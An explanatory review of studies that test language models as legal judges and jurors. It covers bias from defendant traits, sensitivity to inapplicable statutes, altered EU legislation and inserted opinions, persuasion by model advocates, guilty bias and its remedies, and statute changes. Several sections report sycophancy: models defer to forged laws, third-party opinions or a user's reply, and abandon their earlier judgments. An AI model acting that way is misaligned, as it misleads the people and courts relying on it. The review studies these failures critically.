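Newer models still respond to a defendant's background when they play jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write 500 disputed cases under US criminal law, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, while the alleged crime and the evidence stay the same. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. An expert had ranked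 the possible charges from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious).

In nearly all the models, the simulated jurors were more lenient towards the stereotypical defendant when that person's background suited the jurors' politics, and harsher when it clashed, even before the defendant made a statement. But Wu had told the models to act as people with those politics, so a shift may mean that they followed that instruction well. The result is a warning for lawyers who rehearse arguments on simulated juries. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has no assigned politics and a duty to apply the law. The cases in each pair also differ in the defendant's whole life story, so the test can't isolate the effect of one trait. Experiments on sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants, such as the one Posner (2026) gave to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*, have the same limitation.

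*Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) had four models assign blame in personal disputes and swapped the gender of one person at a time. When the edit changed the gender of the person telling the story, 52 to 64 percent of the changed verdicts favoured women. When it changed the other person's gender, 69 to 84 percent did. Most of the affected models in JudiFair showed the opposite bias towards female defendants, so it isn't safe to assume that findings about gender bias in everyday blame also apply to criminal sentences.

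*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of mentioning race and gender at all from the effect of which race and gender are mentioned. Mentioning them moved GPT-4.1's answers by 3.85 logits on average, enough to raise a probability of 50 percent to 98 percent. In a second test, the answers were also systematically more favourable to some groups than others. Comparing only the versions with and without the information would have mixed up these two effects.

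If the case is simple enough, an edit can change almost nothing except the detail being tested. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) uses records of US defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. A program fills in a template with each person's age, race, earlier offences and charge grade, then changes only "White" to "Non-White" or the reverse. This makes the test less realistic, because a few lines about past offences are very different from a case file.

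In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) compare an extra-legal factor with a legally relevant one. They trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from a mid-sized US city to predict what happens at the next hearing, such as a bond decision or a guilty plea. They changed one fact about the defendant at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities shifted. The average shift was 0.32 percentage points for the number of prior cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race.

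The order is reassuring, but going from few prior cases to many may not be the same size of change as going from one race to another. The test also changed the race without changing the court clerks' notes, which matter most to the predictions. If the notes differ between Black and white defendants, the model can still treat the two groups differently without using the race field.

### Does swapping a word test for discrimination?

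The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to the reasoning behind such tests in a 2019 article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. The tests rely on changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race consists largely of social meanings and relations that shape where people live, how the police treat them and how others read their behaviour, so it can't be changed on its own. Whoever designs a test has to decide which of these to hold fixed, and that decision already depends on a view of what makes discrimination wrong.

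Suppose the police search people in one neighbourhood far more often than in another, and most residents of the first belong to a minority. Those residents will have longer criminal records for the same behaviour, so a model that gives longer sentences to people with longer records will punish them more. Changing "minority" to "majority" in one case won't change the model's answer, because the edit leaves the record, which reflects the unequal treatment, the same.

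Rosen and Culotta accept part of this point. They note that counterfactual fairness in the strict sense requires a full causal model, like the one Kusner and colleagues use, and they call their swaps an empirical proxy. A full causal model could show that the neighbourhood affects the record, but it wouldn't resolve Kohler-Hausmann's doubt that race can be one variable in such a model.

A better reply is to claim less for the test. In a 2011 paper, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the effect of a *perceived* trait instead of the trait itself. An experimenter can't change a person's race, but can change what a decision-maker believes about it. This approach suits language models that read only text, because the words are their only input. If a model gives a longer sentence after "Han" is changed to "ethnic minority", and a proper control rules out noise and wording, it has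 used a fact that the law requires it to ignore, which we can call an error without a complete theory of race.

A consistent difference is good evidence of unequal treatment, but if there is no such difference, testers learn little about the facts that stayed fixed. They can edit some of those facts too, such as a name or an address. For the rest, they need to compare error rates between real groups of defendants. Rosen and Culotta did not do this, and it requires a way to tell when the real courts were wrong.

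## Does the answer change with wording, misleading references or outside pressure?

Models often change their answer to a case when someone adds an inapplicable statute, another person's opinion or a persuasive argument. Replacing ordinary words with synonyms has much less effect. But a changed answer isn't always a mistake, because some of these edits alter the facts, the law or the arguments that a judge should consider.

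In *J&H*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the widest range of edits. The team, which shares members with JudiFair's, sorted the edits by the three steps of the legal syllogism (the rule, the facts and the conclusion). For each case, a model had to choose the charge from four options, one correct and three that lawyers easily confuse with it. Ten law graduate students listed the easily confused charges. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 3,323 Chinese cases from the LEVEN collection. Results on 15,806 cases from CAIL2018 were similar. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and only Farui specialises in law.

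| Step | Edit | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Farui |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original case | 77.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 84.9 |
| Rule | Correct statute added | 84.0 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Rule | Statute for a similar crime added | 72.8 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| Rule | Question names a similar crime | 65.3 | 53.6 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 75.8 |
| Facts | Everyday synonym for a random word | 78.2 | 73.8 | 67.1 | 68.8 | 84.7 |
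| Facts | Everyday synonyms for legal elements | 77.3 | 72.1 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 84.5 |
| Facts | Legal synonyms for legal elements | 72.2 | 68.1 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| Facts | Similar crime's elements, from case facts | 68.1 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 56.0 | 80.7 |
| Facts | Similar crime's elements, from the statute | 53.4 | 64.4 | 59.6 | 43.0 | 74.6 |
| Facts | "It was a fine day" | 77.3 | 73.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 | 84.6 |
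| Facts | "It was a stormy day" | 77.5 | 73.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 84.6 |
| Facts | A dark night, perfect for murder | 76.5 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 82.5 |
| Conclusion | Earlier similar crime | 71.8 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 80.6 |
| Conclusion | Pupil's opinion | 71.1 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 42.3 | 74.3 |
| Conclusion | Layperson's opinion | 70.8 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 74.8 |
| Conclusion | Law student's opinion | 64.5 | 57.6 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 67.6 |
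| Conclusion | Lawyer's opinion | 61.0 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 66.0 |
| Conclusion | Judge's opinion | 62.7 | 52.0 | 47.8 | 37.9 | 55.5 |

The abstract of *J&H* mentions typing errors, but the list of edits includes no misspellings. The sentence about the fine day is a control, because it adds text without legal content. It changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.3 points, so the larger drops after other one-sentence edits must come from the content of those sentences. The drops probably understate how many answers changed, since accuracy stays the same when an edit makes one answer wrong and another right.

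### A wrong or altered rule

One of the cleanest edits adds the statute for a similar crime. The statute is genuine but doesn't fit the facts, so the charge should stay the same, even with a note that the model may refer to it. Farui lost only 2.5 points, while Llama 3 lost 21. Adding the correct statute raised every model's score, by 4 to 16 points. The models evidently use the law they receive, sometimes even when it doesn't apply.

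Naming a similar crime in the question hurt performance more than adding its statute did in four of the five models. This matters in practice because a user who asks "Did he commit arson or another crime?" may not realise that the question is leading.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, altered the text of the law itself. ("Sycophancy" is a model's tendency to agree with any claim from a user or document.) Their 1,127 multiple-choice questions concern pairs of EU legal acts, such as a regulation and a later one that repeals part of it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, and three other models checked a sample of 100. Seven models answered each question with no legal text, with the genuine texts, and with texts that Gemini had altered to make a wrong option look right. The prompt included a warning about misleading details. The table gives the percentage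 of correct answers for four of the models, from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | No text | Genuine texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the altered texts led the stronger models to a wrong answer rather than just confusing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers to at least 80 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without any text, although some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses.

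Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but these models may instead read the text more accurately. One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had taken over for saithe, while an older one still governed herring. In the altered text, the new regulation applies to all fishing voyages completed after its publication and replaces all temporary arrangements, and the provisions on herring appear in a different place. The supposedly wrong answer, that the new regulation governs both fish, is therefore arguably right.

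The edit therefore leaves the correct answer unchanged only if the question is what EU law really provided in 1983. If the question is what the supplied texts provide, the edit changes the correct answer, and a model that follows it is right. A model could detect the edit only by remembering the real regulation or noticing a contradiction, and the scores without any text show that the models often didn't know the answer. The results are good evidence that these models won't protect a court from a forged or corrupted statute, but much weaker evidence that they reason badly about law.

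The same seven models also answered medical exam questions with altered background texts. Four of them scored lower with the altered medical texts than with the altered legal ones, although the study presents law as more vulnerable than medicine.

### The same facts in other words

In *J&H*, replacing random words with everyday synonyms changed no model's score by as much as one point, but replacing the words that state the elements with legal synonyms lowered each model's score by 5 to 7 points. Legal experts compiled these synonyms, but words with similar legal meanings can still describe different offences. Changing "took the phone" to "snatched the phone", for example, would suggest forcible seizure instead of theft. If the options included a similar crime, a model might reasonably change its answer. Automatic similarity scores would rarely catch such an error, as the LexFlip results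 showed.

The edits that insert elements of a similar crime are the most doubtful, because they add text to the end of the case facts. If an account of a negligent fire ends with a statement that the person acted intentionally, a reader will take it as a further finding, and arson becomes a plausible answer. Baichuan2 and Llama 3 each lost about 25 points when the elements came from the statute, but some of their changed answers may have been correct for the altered facts.

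Hu and colleagues tried three remedies for these insertions. The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model lost after the statutory elements were added to the text.

| Remedy | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | Llama 3 | Farui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 12 | 37 | 12 |
| Add the statute that best fits the facts | 16 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 33 | 11 | 34 | 15 |
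| Add two example cases | 3 | 6 | 33 | 27 |

Adding the best-fitting statute helped all four models, though it also reveals much of the answer. The two example cases nearly removed the problem in Baichuan2 but more than doubled it in Farui. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, but none of these models had the extensive training in reasoning that later models received, so the result may not apply to those later models.

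A more realistic change of wording is from a lawyer's language to a client's. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, rewrites scenarios from LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tests. It first puts each scenario in calm everyday language to test the effect of lay wording, then rewrites that version in distressed language to test the effect of emotion. The instructions and scoring stay the same. The effects on three frontier models ranged from almost none to a significant decline that grew worse with each step, and they also varied between areas of law.

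Distressed wording sometimes improved a model's answer by emphasising a fact that was less prominent in the original. The edited case then has the same correct answer but is easier. If the model's answer changes from wrong to right, this shows that it had trouble finding the fact in the original, which is a different weakness from being swayed by emotion.

Lay wording can also change the correct answer. In the 2-gram drug case, the stated fact "He did not know that the packet held drugs" might become a mere claim, such as "I swear I had no idea what was in it!" People also leave out facts. *InsufficiencyBench* pairs 58 complete legal queries with 144 versions that lack a fact on which the outcome depends. A good answer to one of these versions identifies the gap instead of guessing. A tester who used the original answer to score a lay rewrite that omits such a fact would wrongly penalise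 a model for asking about it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also argues for testing the way people without lawyers write, but its own trial used only a small sample of exam questions and supports no firm conclusion.

The wording of the question can change a model's answer even when the text of the facts stays the same. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how 15 models, 14 of them open-weight, interpreted insurance contracts in 138 hypothetical disputes. Their judgments were inconsistent across nine ways of posing the question. Rewording the question is closer to a purely label-preserving edit than a lay rewrite is, because it doesn't change the account of what happened.

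### Someone else's conclusion

The largest drops in *J&H* came from sentences such as "A judge thought that the perpetrator committed arson", which add no facts about the fire. Llama 3 lost 30 points after a judge's opinion and almost 26 after a schoolchild's, so most of the effect came from the mention of the wrong crime and not from the speaker's expertise. A judge's opinion is some evidence of the right answer, which could justify deferring to a judge but not to a schoolchild. The speaker made more difference to Farui's results, which fell 11 points after the schoolchild's opinion, 19 after a lawyer's and 29 after a judge's. (The paper's list of edits swaps the labels on the lawyer's and judge's sentences, so the 19 and 29 may be the wrong way round.) Opinions had the largest effect at the beginning or end of the prompt and the smallest in the middle.

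Telling the models that the defendant had previously committed a similar crime lowered Llama 3's score by almost 25 points and the others' by between 1 and 6. This edit generally leaves the correct answer unchanged because the models choose only the charge, but it would often change the answer in a test of sentencing, where recidivism counts.

Newer models have the same weakness. *AFL-Law*, another ICML paper from 2026, tests GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and two versions of Grok 4 on 100 cases from the Indian Supreme Court. An irrelevant expert opinion changed the verdict in 33 percent of cases for Llama 4 and 37 percent for Grok 4-3. Framing the case in favour of one side changed the verdict in 100 percent of cases for the other Grok model and 71 percent for GPT-5.4, or 76 percent when GPT-5.4 reasoned for longer.

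The framing results need more caution than those on expert opinions, because a one-sided account can easily make a disputed fact sound certain. The apparent harm from longer reasoning is also uncertain. If both figures rest on the same 100 cases, the difference is a net five cases. Even if five cases got worse and none improved, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The suite by Chen and colleagues applies a blunter form of pressure by inserting misleading instructions into the case.

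### Angry comments about employers

In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Xie, He and colleagues tested whether public opinion affects how much compensation a model awards. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021, mostly about unpaid wages, and removed the courts' reasoning and rulings. They also collected about 310,000 comments from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, on the subject of work. Five models first decided each case under instructions to follow labour law strictly, then decided it again with a prompt that included statistics about the comments, such as their number and the share that were negative.

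The table gives the average award as a multiple of what the court had ordered.

| Model | Without opinion data | With opinion data | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 | 109% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.82 | 2.65 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.52 | 1.78 | 18% |
| ChatGLM-4 9B | 2.26 | 2.46 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 6% |

All five models awarded too much in their first answers, and in most of them this error was larger than the later increase. The third column of the table, the paper's "inflation multiple", includes this original error. The paper's other headline measure, which reaches 560 for farui-plus, divides the second error by the first, so it becomes very large whenever the first answer is nearly right. If a court awarded 10,000 yuan and a model gave 10,010 and then 11,000, the measure would be 100, although the model's award rose by only about a tenth.

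A few extreme answers also seem to have a large effect on the averages. The average award by farui-plus rose from 1.4 to 16.7 times the court's for workers in elementary occupations, but fell from 5.2 to 1.7 times for service and sales workers.

General anger about employers has no bearing on whether a particular company paid a particular worker, so adding it should not change the correct outcome. But Xie and colleagues write that the opinion data "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt. The two versions may therefore differ in their instructions as well as the comments, and a model no longer told to follow labour law strictly might award more for that reason alone. Keeping the instructions and adding equally long statistics about, say, the weather would show how much of the increase came from public opinion. The models date from about 2024, so the study is also a poor guide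 to current ones.

### Can a better argument change the verdict?

In a real case, the parties are supposed to influence the decision by arguing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much an AI judge's decision depends on which model wrote the arguments. They used 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Twenty model set-ups, mostly from 2025, then acted as judges in about 24,000 trials.

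In each trial, two different advocates argued opposite sides, assigned at random. If a judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. Depending on the judge, the more successful advocate won 58 to 70 percent of trials on average, and 63 to 91 percent in the most uneven pairing. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest advocate and GPT-4o the weakest.

The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) presented this as showing that an AI judge can be talked into a verdict, "sometimes to a striking degree". That is accurate, but a judge nobody could persuade would also be a bad judge. Suttle and Lillis argue that a fair hearing requires both openness to each side and independent judgment, and they don't claim to know the right balance. Changing the advocate is therefore not a label-preserving edit in the usual sense, because the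 better advocate may raise a point that properly decides the case, even though the facts and the law stay the same. There is also no agreed correct outcome, because competent judges had reached opposite conclusions.

The judges may have been responding to better legal points or to better prose. Suttle and Lillis ran eight contests in which a model argued against itself, with one side having seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The side with the summary won all eight, with scores of 51 to 68 percent, so content had some effect. But this advantage was usually much smaller than the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o.

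Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but unlike them, neither ranked GPT-4o last. This may mean that the AI judges responded to something the graduates considered unimportant. The evidence is weak, though, because the graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, little more than chance would produce.

Two further experiments kept the arguments the same, so their results are easier to interpret. The first reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The second gave the judge only the argument against its own earlier decision, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to that decision. The table shows how often the verdict changed. Its third column is calculated from how consistent each model was on repeated runs without any arguments.

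| Judge | Order reversed | Expected from repeat runs | Opposing argument, fresh prompt | Same argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 3–6% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 8–15% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 7–13% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (chat) | 16% | 8–15% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 28–40% | 82% | 77% |

The order of the arguments has no legal weight, so if a model changes its verdict when the order is reversed, the change is an error or noise. Noise could explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes, but not all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict about as often as if it had tossed a coin, which also explains why it had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade in the main experiment. It could hardly tell strong arguments from weak ones when it saw both, but it accepted nearly any argument it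 saw alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to abandon its decision when the same argument came as a reply from the user. The legal content was identical, so the difference comes from the form of the exchange. If a court let parties respond to such a model's draft decision, a party who made an argument in reply would have an advantage over an opponent who had made it in the original filing.

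## Does the verdict change when a decisive fact or the law changes?

The verdict often doesn't change. Small and medium-sized language models frequently convict in both versions of a case, even when the edited version contains a fact that defeats the charge. Wang and colleagues call this *guilty bias*. Training a model on paired cases nearly eliminates the bias on similar pairs, but the trained model can still convict when the supporting evidence is missing. Models also keep their old answer too often when the law changes and the facts stay the same.

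### How often do models convict both times?

Wang and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, on 1,150 held-out pairs from CAIL-MC. The published percentages imply that Qwen convicted in both versions of 54 percent of the pairs, and GLM in 45 percent. The opposite error was rare, with Qwen rejecting about 1 percent of the supported charges and GLM about 5 percent.

Both models did worst when the edit added a justification, such as self-defence. Qwen still convicted in about 88 percent of those pairs and GLM in about 61 percent, compared with 30 and 44 percent when the edit removed an element of the offence. This may be because a self-defence case still describes the whole act, such as a stabbing, and so still reads like a crime.

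Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, attribute the bias to training material that contains few acquittals and describes the facts according to the prosecution's account.

Wang and colleagues use the pair-by-pair score described earlier, *safe repair*, to avoid rewarding general leniency. The score considers only pairs in which the unmodified model convicts in both cases. It is the share of those pairs in which the modified model rejects the charge in the edited case and still upholds it in the original. The table gives the results for four methods, in percent, with Qwen first and GLM second.

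| Method | False convictions corrected | Correct convictions kept | Safe repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the pairs | 96 / 95 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 95 |
| PROSE | 85 / 67 | 91 / 94 | 76 / 62 |
| OBJECTION | 89 / 88 | 62 / 46 | 54 / 37 |
| Debate-Feedback | 44 / 38 | 96 / 88 | 41 / 34 |

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on 9,181 pairs with the correct answers, did best by far. OBJECTION, which has the model argue for the defence before it decides, corrected nearly nine in ten false convictions but also overturned many correct ones. Debate-Feedback, in which three copies of the model debate the case, corrected fewer than half of the false convictions.

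### How PROSE edits a model

Wang and colleagues' method, PROSE, slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into an answer. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. If the model gets both cases in a pair right, the difference between these lists for the two cases shows roughly how it separates an unsupported charge from a supported one.

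Wang and colleagues first checked whether these differences carry over to new cases. They averaged the differences and added the result to the model's numbers in unseen cases where it wrongly convicted. This weakened the guilty verdict, most clearly around layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers. Subtracting the average generally had the opposite effect. When they fitted the direction to each case and added enough of it, the verdict changed in 71 to 83 percent of the cases. But the same change also weakened the correct conviction in the original case.

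PROSE tries to correct the false conviction without this damage:

1. For each false conviction in the training set, it combines the difference learned from correct pairs with the change that would most quickly weaken this particular verdict.
2. It reduces the part of the combined change that would also weaken correct convictions. Removing that part completely left only 10 to 20 percent of Qwen's false convictions correctable, so PROSE removes just a fifth of it.
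3. It searches for a small push that takes the verdict just past the boundary between conviction and acquittal.
4. It calculates a change to the weights of one layer that reproduces these pushes, with a penalty for altering the model's response to cases it already judged correctly.

PROSE applies these steps separately to missing elements, justifications and lack of criminal responsibility. The edited model then answers as usual, without needing a second version of the case. The whole edit took 1.1 hours for Qwen and 2.1 hours for GLM on one consumer graphics card.

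The penalty in the last step is essential. Without it, safe repair fell from 62 to 3 percent. GLM corrected 99.8 percent of its false convictions but kept only 2.9 percent of the matching correct convictions, because it rejected almost every charge.

The mix of edits in CAIL-MC somewhat inflates PROSE's overall scores. On Qwen, PROSE safely repaired 83 percent of the false convictions involving criminal responsibility, such as insanity, but only 57 percent of those involving a missing element of the offence. On GLM, the figures were 84 and 42 percent. Edits about criminal responsibility make up almost half of CAIL-MC, whereas in Jeong and Lee's collection of real Korean acquittals, 69 percent depended on an element of the offence.

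### What did fine-tuning learn?

The evidence-removal set in CAIL-MC shows that fine-tuning did not solve the problem, despite its 96 percent safe repair. The set's 270 cases come from two other Chinese collections, LeCaRD and Criminal-S. Each case has four versions: the full facts, the two shortened versions described earlier, and a bare accusation, which is a single sentence that names the charge and gives no facts. A model should uphold the charge in two of the versions and reject it in the other two. The table gives Qwen's results in percent.

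| Method | LeCaRD: accuracy | False-guilty | False-not-guilty | Criminal-S: accuracy | False-guilty | False-not-guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.7 | 85.0 | 3.6 | 66.9 | 63.0 | 3.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.6 | 94.3 | 6.4 | 51.0 | 96.5 | 1.5 |
| PROSE | 70.4 | 45.7 | 13.6 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 13.8 |
| OBJECTION | 73.6 | 15.0 | 37.9 | 73.4 | 20.5 | 32.8 |
| Debate-Feedback | 66.8 | 53.6 | 12.9 | 67.9 | 44.3 | 20.0 |

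Fine-tuned Qwen behaved much like a program that upholds every charge, which would get 50 percent right. Fine-tuning made Qwen worse on both collections. GLM showed the same pattern, and its false-guilty rate on Criminal-S rose from 84 to 97 percent after fine-tuning.

The most likely explanation, suggested earlier, is that the models learned how the pairs were constructed and convict unless the text contains an excuse. In every training case with an unsupported charge, the text contained a fact that defeated the charge, such as an attack on the defendant, a psychiatric finding or an honest mistake. No charge failed merely for lack of evidence, so nothing in the training would correct such a rule. The held-out pairs can't expose it either, because the same language model wrote them under the same instructions. A model could therefore reach 96 percent safe repair either by knowing the law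 of self-defence or by recognising how DeepSeek writes about it.

The drop could instead have come from using a different collection of cases. Wang and colleagues largely ruled this out by rewriting the 1,150 original test cases from CAIL-MC itself. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Qwen upheld the charge. The last row is the constant shift in the verdict margin described earlier.

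| Method | Bare accusation | Full facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| PROSE | 10.3 | 86.1 |
| Constant subtracted | 0.2 | 69.4 |

Qwen upheld almost every bare accusation before fine-tuning and every one after it. Fine-tuning raised its score on the matched pairs to nearly 100 percent but did not fix this problem.

A stricter threshold for conviction doesn't correct fine-tuned Qwen, because its average guilty margin was higher for bare accusations (4.84) than for the full facts (4.59). When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold until the model rejected most bare accusations, it also rejected 81 percent of the cases with full facts. Fine-tuned GLM may be easier to correct, because its margin rose from 4.5 for a bare accusation to 6.9 for the full facts, but Wang and colleagues report the threshold test only for Qwen.

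PROSE used the same training pairs but responded much better to the evidence. It still upheld nearly half of the unsupported charges in the two other collections. On Criminal-S, its average margin was negative for bare accusations but slightly positive when one necessary fact was missing. Most of these errors therefore probably come from cases with partial evidence, which are also more realistic than one-sentence accusations. With Qwen, PROSE made fewer false convictions on Criminal-S than the unmodified model but rejected more supported charges, so its overall accuracy was only 1.5 points higher.

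### Does adding a defence lawyer help?

OBJECTION changes how the model reaches its verdict without changing its weights. The same model plays both judge and defence lawyer. As judge, it considers the same three levels of liability as CAIL-MC, which are elements, justification and responsibility. At each level the judge gives a provisional answer, the lawyer argues against it, and the judge decides again. If the charge fails at any level, the process stops.

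Jeong and Lee illustrate this with a Korean case in which a man attacked the defendant with a knife after a card game. Someone took the knife away, and the defendant held the attacker down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes until the police arrived. The attacker died. The model's first answer was that the danger had ended once the knife was gone. Its argument in the lawyer's role was that the attacker had kept struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. Its answer then switched to accepting self-defence, although no fact had changed.

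To avoid artificial cases, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 real judgments from Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals. They compared OBJECTION with LJPIV, a model that earlier researchers had designed to be trained on acquittals written by a language model. LJPIV had a false-guilty rate of 9 percent on test cases from the same source as its training cases, but 83 percent on the real acquittals. The change from Chinese to Korean cases may explain some of the difference. But a similar model that wasn't trained on synthetic acquittals had a rate of 84 percent on the Korean ones, so the training had almost no benefit there.

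The next table compares OBJECTION on the Korean cases with a structured prompt that covers the same three stages without a lawyer. Figures are in percent.

| Model | False-guilty, no lawyer | With lawyer | False-not-guilty, no lawyer | With lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7 | 46.4 | 45.1 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2 | 29.9 | 1.2 | 36.1 |

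The abstract highlights Qwen's result, the most favourable. Llama had more false convictions with the lawyer than without. GPT-4.1-mini barely improved, from 59.7 to 58.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 76.8 to 62.0 percent. None of these is among the leading models of late 2026, and the results vary too much to predict how a newer model would respond.

The lawyer seems to work mostly by making the model more reluctant to convict. In a test on another set of Chinese cases, adding the lawyer lowered Qwen's false-guilty rate from 38.8 to 23.2 percent but raised its false-not-guilty rate from 2.0 to 21.6 percent. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the decision boundary, not as an improvement in reasoning. They defend the trade-off by arguing that a false conviction is irreversible while a false acquittal can be corrected. Replacing the lawyer with a neutral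 critic raised the false-guilty rate to 56.4 percent, so a second look at the case isn't enough by itself to lower that rate.

Many of the false acquittals on the Korean cases did not come from doubt about the facts. Of Qwen's 404 false acquittals, 370 came at the stage that checks the elements of the offence. In roughly two-thirds of those 370, the model found the elements satisfied in its reasoning but not in its verdict.

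Real acquittals avoid the stock phrases of model-written cases, but they have no matched convictions, so a correct acquittal doesn't show which fact the model relied on. Many of the courts also acquitted for lack of proof. If the description mainly sets out the prosecution's allegations, it may omit why the court found the evidence weak, and even a careful reader might convict.

The pairs in CAIL-MC show this drawback more directly. OBJECTION corrected 89 percent of Qwen's false convictions, but in more than a third of the pairs it also overturned the correct conviction in the original case. It did better when evidence was missing, with the highest accuracy of any method in the Qwen table above. This makes sense, since its instructions tell the model to look for reasonable doubt. But Wang and colleagues found that the methods that add criticism or debate took 47 to 467 times as long per case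 as PROSE.

### When the statute changes

A change in the law can make a correct verdict wrong even if the facts stay the same. Suppose China raised the first threshold for methamphetamine from 10 grams to 15. The man who sold 12 grams would face an ordinary maximum of three years instead of a minimum of seven, while the man who sold 2 grams would be unaffected. A model that had memorised the old thresholds would still be right about the second man but wrong about the first.

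In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of changes to statutes. They divided statutes into six parts: who commits the offence, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the mental state and the sentence. An amendment can widen or narrow the scope of a provision, add or remove a condition, or change the punishment. This gives 31 types of revision. For each type, they applied the metamorphic testing described earlier, writing small test cases and specifying how the outcomes before and after the revision should relate.

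The five models tested were reliable when the revision should have made no difference, but struggled when it should have changed the outcome. Their reliability on the unaffected cases is weak evidence that they understood the revision, because a model that ignored it would also pass. The language models adapted better only when the revision changed the punishment, perhaps because a model can copy a new sentencing range from the text but has to compare a new condition for guilt with the facts.

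Han and colleagues also compared revisions that state a change explicitly with versions that express it indirectly. Every model did better with the explicit wording. The researchers suggest that the models may match keywords instead of understanding the provision. Indirect wording is harder for people too, so the results don't prove this. But a test using only explicit amendments would overestimate how well a model can follow new law.

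These failures are compatible with the study by Molfetta and colleagues, in which the stronger models readily followed altered EU legislation. The altered texts in that study made one of the listed answers look right, whereas LawShift requires a model to apply an amendment to the facts of a case. LawShift also treats the new text as the law in force, so a tester has to tell the model which version governs the case.

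Few legal benchmarks test whether a model applies the right version of the law. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, includes a review of 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. The gold answers cite statutes in 44 of them, but only 9 record which version of the statute they use, and none grades a model on the version. Changes in the law can also distort scores on ordinary paired tests. If the gold outcome comes from an old judgment and the legislature has since amended the provision, a model that correctly applies current law could lose marks.

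### Swapping the provision while keeping the facts

A judgment usually names the law it relies on, and readers may take this as evidence that the law determined the outcome. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this in *Cited but Not Consulted* by keeping the facts the same and changing the provision in the question. For example, they asked whether the facts of a case showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then asked the same about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. Their other tasks involved US court decisions and confidentiality agreements. They used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

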